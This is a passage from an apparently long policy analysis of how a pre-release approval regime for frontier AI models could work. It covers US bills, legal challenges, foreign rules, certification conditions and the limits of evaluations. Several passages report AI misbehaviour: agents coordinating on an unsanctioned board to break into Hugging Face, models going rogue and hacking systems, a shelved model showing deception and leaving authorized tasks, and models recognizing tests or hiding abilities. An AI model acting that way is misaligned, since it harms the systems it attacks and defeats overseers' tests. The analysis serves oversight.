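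This comes close to approval, but it lacks a pass mark. A company must take part in the program before releasing a model, but may then release it even if the tests go badly. The department would write the company a report on the risks but could not refuse release. The bill also defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover purely internal use. The bill seems designed as a first stage. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

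Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. The largest would also need assessments from private organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. Companies would make their own release decisions, but the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." This means, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

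The procedure for these emergency orders is the most detailed in any of the bills:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on new findings.
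4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on certain constitutional claims. Since the June directive lasted 18 days, a similar episode under this bill could be over before a judge looked at the evidence. But the company would at least have received the basis for the order in writing and the criteria for lifting it.

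The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to address what happened in June, but perhaps not completely. Whether the clause applies depends on the reason the government gives, and Commerce could say that it was acting to keep technology from foreign intelligence services.

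Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after an incident, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to turn it off. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. Five days without an answer would count as a refusal, and the company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

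| | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Until the developer joins the testing program | Only by emergency order | Only by order after an incident |
| Agency | Energy | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Access to evidence | Code, data and weights on request | Assessors' full reports and supporting material | Subpoenas, and inspection after an order |
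| Largest penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order, and up to 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Recall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special route of appeal | None | Hearing, then district court | Petition, then appeals court |

A fourth proposal may matter more because of who is behind it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests.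 The report leaves open whether a company would have to wait for a decision or could go ahead unless the government objected, and only the first would be an approval regime.

None of these proposals has become law. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. However, Sen. Blackburn's office has published a much broader draft that includes a title with the same headings. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act has been in House committees since July. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

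### How a court challenge might go

A clear statute would remove the most obvious legal risk. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A permanent approval regime built on the export-control act could be challenged under both rulings. Judges usually give the government more latitude on national security, but that would help defend a single emergency order more than a standing system for domestic releases.

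If a statute merely told an agency to approve "safe" models, a company might also argue that Congress had given away its power to make law. Such arguments rarely succeed, and the Supreme Court rejected one in 2025 in a case about telephone subsidies. Still, the statute would be easier to defend if it named the harms that matter, as the FRONTIER Act does with its figures for deaths and damage.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary impose fines after an agency hearing, and a company would probably challenge that under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. The FRONTIER Act seems safer because it would have the attorney general go to court to collect fines.

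The First Amendment objection is harder to assess. Courts have long been hostile to rules that require official permission to publish. In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to post encryption software online used this argument against export controls, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that source code can be protected speech. AI companies could make the same argument about a model. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than a paper that explains an algorithm, because people can't read weights and mainly use them to make a computer do something. In 2001, an appeals court accepted that code is partly speech but still upheld limits on a program for decrypting DVDs, because the limits addressed what the program did.

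An approval law would therefore be legally safest if it regulated what models can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, and not the opinions in their output. A condition about political bias would invite a challenge that the government might well lose. A ban on releasing weights for anyone to download would also be more vulnerable to challenge than a ban on selling access to a model over the internet, because it looks more like a ban on publication.

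In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a court. If judges treated models as speech, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review could be a weakness. The drafters therefore have another reason to include deadlines, written reasons and an early hearing before a judge, all of which companies want anyway.

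### The states and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none sets up an approval regime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which lawmakers passed in May 2026, as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models.

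These laws give officials information and let them punish companies that withhold it. A company can still release an alarming model as long as the paperwork it files is honest.

A state could in principle go further, but Congress may soon prevent that. In its legislative framework, the White House asked for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

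The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act has no end date. States could not impose new requirements on developers for safety disclosures, outside audits, incident reports, or certification or other approval before a release. States would keep their general consumer, criminal and child-protection laws. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws.

One federal regulator would be better placed than 50 state regulators to judge a model that a company releases everywhere at once. But if Congress preempts state approval laws and drops the proposed federal power to block a model, the country will have less legal power to require approval than it has now. A sensible bargain would preempt state approval laws only once a federal approval power takes effect.

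### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

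The Act provides most of what the US lacks, apart from approval. It doesn't require approval in the strict sense, since a developer can put a model on the market without the Commission's permission, though Salvador would probably still call it approval because of the power to recall. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has little power over a model still in development.

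Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Although the process is called filing, in practice officials test the model's answers and can decline to register it, so it is approval in the strict sense for the services it covers.

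Most of China's testing concerns content, above all whether the model produces text that the government forbids. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public. China's system shows that a state can vet hundreds of AI services before launch in the system's first two years, but it provides much less evidence about whether a regulator can judge catastrophic risk. A list of forbidden topics is far easier to test against than a condition such as "does not help build a biological weapon."

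| Rules | Main power over a release | Approval in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Early access and requests to limit a launch | No |
| US export-control letter | License for access by foreign nationals | No, since it requires no tests |
| California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure and penalties | No |
| European Union | Evaluation, restriction and recall once a model is on the market | No |
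| China | Assessment and registration before public launch | Yes, mainly for content |

### Writing the law before the accident

Supporters of an approval regime often hope that a serious accident will create the votes for it, so they conclude they should have a bill ready. The history of US drug law supports this advice, with some complications.

Congress had been debating a new food and drug law for more than four years when the sulfanilamide poisonings began in the fall of 1937. Opposition from manufacturers had stalled the first bill, from 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed a law by June 1938, partly because lawmakers had already argued through much of it. But they added the power to keep a new drug off the market only after the deaths. That power was weak, since a company could start selling after 60 days if the FDA hadn't objected.

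The second case fits the advice better. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. His bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when newspapers reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed a version of the bill that October. Companies could previously sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object, but the new law required them to get the FDA's approval first and to prove that their drugs work.

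Thalidomide was a safety failure, though, and existing US law had largely worked. Congress required proof of effectiveness because Kefauver's bill already contained that requirement. The price measures he cared about most didn't pass. An accident can lead legislators to pass a provision that is already drafted, even if it has little to do with the accident.

If a model caused a disaster next month, the most complete bills available to Congress would be the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Both would let the government stop a model in an emergency, but neither would make a company prove anything to the government before release. Congress could pass one of them in a few weeks and consider the problem solved. Supporters of approval would do better to have a full text of their own ready, perhaps as an extra title for one of those bills, with a default ban that starts on a later date or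 when a stated trigger occurs.

The two drug cases don't show that an AI accident would also lead to a law. People remember them because they ended in laws, and many disasters don't. The Center for American Progress mentions numerous recently disclosed incidents in which models went rogue and hacked other systems, and Congress has so far responded only with proposals. Acting was also easier after the drug disasters because the victims were identifiable, many were children, and one product was plainly to blame in each case. An AI accident might be harder to trace, or so large that passing a law afterward would do little good.

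A statute also takes time to produce a working regulator. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write their main rules and developers a year to publish their frameworks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years later, even though it did not have to set up an approval process. Having a bill ready could save Congress months of drafting, but the regulator would still need conditions to apply and tests to check whether models meet them.

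## What would a model have to show before it could be approved?

A model would have to meet every condition in its certification basis. In aviation, such conditions are narrow. For example, the manufacturer of a twin-engined airliner has to show that the aircraft can climb at a gradient of 1.2 percent, or 12 feet for every 1,000 feet it travels, with one engine dead. This is required because an engine can fail when the aircraft is already going too fast to stop on the runway. Test pilots can cut an engine and measure the climb.

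Another rule, which *Certified Safe* quotes, protects passengers leaving a dark cabin. It requires the power supply to keep each emergency light bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing, in the worst surrounding conditions. Both rules address a particular way that people could die and set a measurable threshold, rather than requiring in general terms that the aircraft be safe.

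Salvador wants a general code for all foreseeable AI models, with extra conditions for unusual ones. The FAA does this with aircraft, and its special conditions for the Airbus A380 included one for the stairways between its decks and another for strong radio fields. The code would also vary with the planned use, much as the FAA has separate rules for airplanes and helicopters. A model that only trusted employees can use may need fewer conditions about bias than a public one, but more about sabotage, since it could be working on its developer's own software and security systems.

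### What makes a good condition

Salvador wants every condition to be demonstrable, meaning a test for it exists or soon will. The test has to pass models that meet the condition and fail those that don't. Both kinds of accuracy matter more as the number of conditions grows. Suppose each test wrongly fails a compliant model 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. With 20 conditions, a model that meets all of them would pass every test only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Retests would allow many of those models to pass, but they would also give noncompliant models another chance to pass.

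Conditions should also be specific, with numbers wherever possible. In one of Salvador's examples, a public model must show a low enough rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes.

Finally, the list should be comprehensive enough that a model that meets every condition is ready for deployment. The usual way to build such a list is threat modeling, a computer security technique in which defenders work out how harm could occur. Salvador would add public comment, discussion between agencies and commissioned studies. Public comment has worked before. People who responded to the 2022 export controls on chips found loopholes, and officials cited their comments heavily when updating the controls a year later.

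These aims conflict. A requirement that the model will not cause a catastrophe covers everything, but no experiment can show that a model meets it. Requiring a score below 20 percent on a particular virology quiz is easy to check but covers very little. Salvador warns that a list of highly specific conditions may leave out something important while giving an illusion of safety.

### From a threat to a condition

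Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, is now close to release, and the regulator is worried about biological weapons. The threat model needs to state who might cause the harm, what they currently lack and how Heron could supply it. Possible attackers include someone with some training in biology but no experience with weapons, a thief who copies the weights, and a skilled team trying to make something new. Each of these threats calls for a different condition for approval.

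| Route to harm | Possible condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A novice gets expert help through the public service | Heron raises novices' success at harmless stand-in tasks by no more than 5 percentage points over internet search | Controlled trial, plus attempts by outside testers to get around the safeguards |
| A thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards | The company's storage withstands attackers with stated resources | Inspections and simulated break-ins |
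| A skilled team gets help with a new weapon | Only vetted institutions can use Heron for advanced biology | Vetting records, plus attempts to get access under false pretenses |

Heron can meet the first condition if it either lacks the knowledge to help or reliably refuses to. The company has to test a version of Heron without its safeguards to show that it lacks the knowledge, or let skilled people attack the safeguards to show that it reliably refuses. A thief gains little by stealing a model that lacks the knowledge, but securing the weights is essential if Heron only refuses, because a thief can train the refusals away.

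Nobody can plan the trial until someone has chosen the number in the condition, because that number also determines how many people the trial needs. Suppose that 100 novices work with Heron and 100 without it, and that 14 of the first group succeed against 10 of the second. The best estimate is a 4-point increase, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 5-point decrease to a 13-point increase, so the trial hasn't shown that the increase is below the 5-point limit. If 10 percent of each group succeeded, the company would need about 280 people per group to rule out an increase of more than 5 points, but only about 70 to rule out one of more than 10.

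Science alone can't settle that choice, because it depends on how much extra risk of a mass killing the public should accept in return for a useful model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI regulation, and the first is that harms and acceptable risks are not defined.

### Why the list may never be complete

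Threat modeling can only cover routes to harm that someone has imagined, a worry Carpenter and Ezell raised about any list of AI's dangers. In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. A list that covered only the risks of public release would have missed these.

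Experience helps, but it tends to produce standards that fit past accidents. In 1983, a fire filled the cabin of Air Canada Flight 797 with smoke, and 23 people died. The next year the FAA required airlines to install emergency lighting near the floor, where passengers can see it under the smoke. Aviation became very safe partly by repeating this process for decades. It is a much worse way to learn about a technology whose first serious accident could kill far more people or be irreversible.

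Safeguards that work separately can also fail together. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that pilots could keep control if one or two failed. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and the debris disabled all three systems, and more than 100 people died. Checking each system separately would not have revealed that a single engine failure could disable them all.

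Something similar has already happened with AI. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A condition about what one agent does alone would not have covered this. Testing every combination of conditions isn't realistic either, since a list of only 30 contains 435 pairs and more than 4,000 groups of three.

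OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of danger thresholds and safeguards (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That was sensible, but it was also another case of changing the standards to fit the last accident.

### Approving models with an incomplete list

A regulator could begin with broad principles and write precise rules later. Salvador suggests that early certification bases lean towards principles while regulators have little experience and models are still poorly understood. The first version might require only that a model give no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. After a few reviews, the regulator would know which trials worked and could add a numerical threshold. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. According to Carpenter and Ezell,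 the FDA's review standards developed alongside new methods in pharmacology and experimental design.

But principles leave more to the regulator's judgment. A company can't be sure in advance what "meaningful help" means, and a hostile official could interpret it strictly for one company and loosely for another. Principles are safer when the regulator publishes the reasons for its decisions, which become precedents for later applicants.

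Another option is to ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Salvador recommends one for conditions too abstract for a single test. He suggests laying out the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a method engineers have used for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The main claim goes at the top, with smaller claims beneath it and test results or other evidence at the bottom. For Heron, the top claim might be that public release won't noticeably increase the risk of a biological attack. The branches would cover novices, thieves and skilled teams, and an examiner could look for missing branches as well as weak evidence.

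Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha in 1988. Under this approach the operator, who knows the most about the system, has to search for its dangers instead of waiting for the regulator to list them. But the operator also wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that those responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. An AI regulator would need staff whose job is to look for flaws in the developer's safety case, and it should probably pay outsiders to do the same.

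British safety law also covers dangers that no rule mentions. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable," which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The same duty would be useful for AI, because a model that meets every written condition may still present risks that its developer could cheaply reduce.

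The benefit of a safeguard is hard to calculate because it depends on the odds of a disaster. Suppose a safeguard would halve a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster that kills a million people. It would save 50 lives a year on average, and if a life is worth $10 million, the company should be willing to spend at least $500 million a year on it. If the original chance was really 1 in 100,000, the figure falls to $50 million. Nobody can currently estimate such odds well enough to choose between the two. The costs are easier to measure. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it needs, but whether this is disproportionate depends almost entirely on the unknown probability.

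A workable first regime would probably combine these methods. A few firm limits would apply to the gravest harms, a safety case would cover the rest, and the company would have to adopt any further safeguard clearly worth its cost. The firm limits are necessary because the other two methods don't set a clear point at which the regulator must refuse approval.

### Drafts that already exist

An approval regime could start from the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which covers the most capable models. A company that signs up agrees to assess four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a model. It also has to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and send the European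 Commission a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market.

The code already influences how companies organize their work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers and a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that any developer could adapt, drawing mainly on the code's safety chapter, but said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

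The code could supply headings and procedures for a certification basis, but it leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each company. An approval regulator would have to make that decision itself, because otherwise two companies could submit the same evidence for equally dangerous models and get different results.

The companies' own frameworks have the same gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds a shared structure, in which a company names abilities that would create a severe risk and promises particular security measures and safeguards once a model has those abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is built around such capability levels. These documents are the best source of draft thresholds, because the people who wrote them have access to the models.

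The thresholds also change. Besides OpenAI's rewrite, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, such as a better understanding of the danger, but under an approval regime it shouldn't be able to do so on its own while its model is under review. The purpose of a certification basis is to make the company and the regulator agree on the conditions before they see the results.

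On November 17, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed that the government write the standards. Targeted News Service carries his announcement of the plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies create a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, along with a plan to implement it.

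Kelly takes the idea from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident's effects could reach. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, from basic precautions for organisms that rarely make healthy people ill to sealed suits for work with viruses such as Ebola. In both systems, a manager who knows the hazard can look up the safeguards.

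Finding the right level would be much harder for AI. A nuclear facility can weigh and identify its material, but nobody knows what a new model can do until it has been tested. The scale would also need a level at which no existing safeguard is good enough. Otherwise, companies could release any dangerous model as long as they used the required safeguards. Kelly's plan calls for federal examiners inside the companies but doesn't mention a power to refuse release.

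Six months still seems feasible for a rough scale, because agencies could borrow much of it from the EU code and the company frameworks. That isn't long enough to find out whether each boundary is in the right place. But Kelly argues convincingly for starting with the scale, because without standards regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts face more uncertainty when deciding who is liable.

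Congress may soon need such a document. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals from the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the House, would require models to meet government safety standards and officials to test them before public or internal deployment. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long. Having a draft standard ready when the bill passed might let Congress shorten that period. The administration's framework can't serve as a public starting point because it is unpublished.

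### Two trial runs

Two decisions from the fall of 2026 give some idea of how a regulator might judge a model. The first concerns Anthropic's August report, which contains something close to a safety case about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. One of its eight claims is that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that the company's threat modeling is sufficient, so Anthropic tries to prove that its list of threats is complete, and a reader can dispute that.

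Anthropic's report claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on four weaker arguments, about earlier models, deliberately bad training, the actual training and direct tests, and calls some of their conclusions only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Combining the arguments is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons, but a shared weakness would make the combined case less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognizes tests could look good in several kinds of evidence at once.

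Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

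A regulator could reasonably have approved those models and rejected the argument for them. The grounds it recorded would then matter a great deal, because an approval based on the models' limited ability provides almost no evidence about the next, more capable model. If the certification basis required only that risk be low, Anthropic could cite the approval as support for its methods, even though the reviewers had found them inadequate.

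For this review, METR had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, though it did neither. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

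That result is awkward for anyone writing approval conditions. The reviewers had extensive private data, yet a verdict of "plausible" would leave a regulator unsure whether the condition had been met. METR explains in its accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. More access wouldn't necessarily fix this, but a clearer threshold might, as might a rule about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is ambiguous. Under an approval regime, the company would normally bear it.

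In the second decision, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

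This is good evidence that a developer can apply a standard for behavior strictly enough to stop a valuable product. It also suggests that a certification basis limited to dangerous knowledge, such as biology and hacking, would leave out a kind of failure that one leading company already treats as disqualifying. But OpenAI was judging its own model and could have lowered the standard, and a competitor might have released a similar model.

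A regulator would have to say in advance how much deception is too much. It could compare each new model with one already in use, which is easier than choosing an absolute limit. The FDA does something similar for many medical devices, which manufacturers can sell after showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. But standards could slip a little with each comparison. If each model is allowed to be 2 percent worse than the last, the tenth successor could be about 22 percent worse than the original. Comparing each model with a fixed reference would prevent this.

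### Why the drafting comes first

The conditions for approval affect how large a test must be as well as what it measures. In the Heron trial, the choice between a 5-point and a 10-point margin changed the number of volunteers fourfold, which also changed the budget and the schedule. If a company's safety case will rely on how it trained the model, the company also needs to know before training starts which records to keep, because it can't recreate them afterward.

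Writing the conditions late would also make the decision less trustworthy. Once a model's score is known, a company that has spent heavily on it will argue for a threshold it passes, and officials who dislike the company can set one it fails. Agreeing on the conditions before the first application makes both harder.

The drafters could test each version of their list on models whose history is already known, rather than work alone until the list is perfect. If a draft would have refused every model now in public use, it is probably too strict, or the drafters have to explain why those releases were mistakes. If it would have approved GPT-6.1 Astra, they should find out what OpenAI's tests detected that their conditions didn't. CAISI could begin this testing with volunteers from the companies before Congress passes any of the bills.

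## Are evaluations good enough to decide an approval?

Evaluations can now give a regulator good grounds for refusing some models, but they can rarely show that a model is safe enough to approve. Most of them began as research tools. A researcher who wants to know whether models are getting better at hacking can use a noisy test, because the errors tend to even out over many models. A regulator has to decide about one model, so it needs to know how often the test gives the wrong answer, and it needs to get much the same result when it repeats the test. The result also has to hold when customers use the model in ways the testers didn't try.

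### What wrong answers cost

*Certified Safe* calls for tests with high sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of compliant models that pass, and specificity is the share of noncompliant models that fail. For Salvador, a positive result means that the model meets the condition, whereas in medicine it usually means that the patient has the disease.

The chance of wrongly failing a compliant model grows with the number of conditions, as in the earlier example with 20 conditions. Even if a compliant model has a 99 percent chance of passing each test, its chance of passing 50 independent tests is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so about 40 percent of compliant models would fail at least one.

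The obvious remedy is to let companies repeat a failed test. Suppose 100 models apply, of which 90 meet every condition and 10 breach one each. Every test has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The table shows how many models the regulator would approve on average under three rules.

| | One attempt at each test | One retest after each failure | Best of three on every test |
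|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant models approved, out of 90 | 54 | 90 | 89 |
| Noncompliant models approved, out of 10 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Retests let nearly all the compliant models pass, but they also triple the number of noncompliant ones that get through. If a wrongful refusal costs $500 million in lost sales and a wrongful approval causes $50 billion of damage on average, retests save about $18 billion in sales and add about $64 billion of damage. These amounts are invented, but retests do more harm than good whenever a wrongful approval is more than about 27 times as costly as a wrongful refusal. Running every test three times and using the majority result works much better, although it triples the amount of testing.

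Repeating a test removes only the errors due to chance. A test that misses a danger because of its design will probably miss it all three times.

Nobody knows these error rates for most tests of frontier models. To measure specificity, testers need models that they know breach the condition, and they can build some for this purpose. Salvador cites research on "password-locked" models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Testers then try to bring out the ability without the password. If they succeed with all of 29 locked models, they can be 95 percent confident that their method works at least 90 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it works at least 99 percent of the time, they would need 299 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to abilities hidden in this way, and a flaw that arises by accident may be harder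 to find than a planted one.

Other regulators can be much more exact. The FAA requires commercial space launch operators to show that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast is no more than 0.0001. Salvador doesn't expect that kind of precision for AI, and he thinks approval might work without it. He suggests that a protected test environment could let researchers observe models on a large scale and partly make up for the lack of the decades of experience that drug and aircraft regulators have.

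### Abilities that outgrow the tests

METR's "time horizon" is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. Testers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

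In early 2026 the best models could complete almost all of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the set were that long, and METR had often guessed how much time people would need for them. If a rule required tighter security for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, the estimate would put Claude Opus 4.6 below the limit, but the data would also be compatible with a horizon almost three times the limit.

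Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

An independent reanalysis shows why such a measure can suit a researcher better than a regulator. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.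 Someone forecasting AI progress can tolerate such errors because the trend changes little, but a regulator would be relying on the figure for a single model.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that treated each tenfold increase as an equal step in danger would be misleading.

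METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Results were weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a regulator who sees a high score on checkable tasks still can't be sure what a model can do in messier work, and AI can't yet take over designing the tests.

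Keeping evaluations up to date by timing human experts on new tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million. At METR's doubling rate for the length of tasks models can complete, models would be ready for tasks four times as long in a little over seven months, and the same exercise would then take 12,800 hours.

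The "upper bound" in that title refers to an argument that regulators would often like to use. If a model fails at fairly easy tasks, it very probably can't do the much harder ones that could cause a disaster, so testers don't have to examine its motives or its safeguards. The argument stops working once models pass all the tasks the testers have.

A 50 percent success rate is also the wrong standard for many dangers. It is convenient for comparing models, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only an occasional success. An approval test should use the success rate that matters for the threat being tested.

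### A trial with 153 novices

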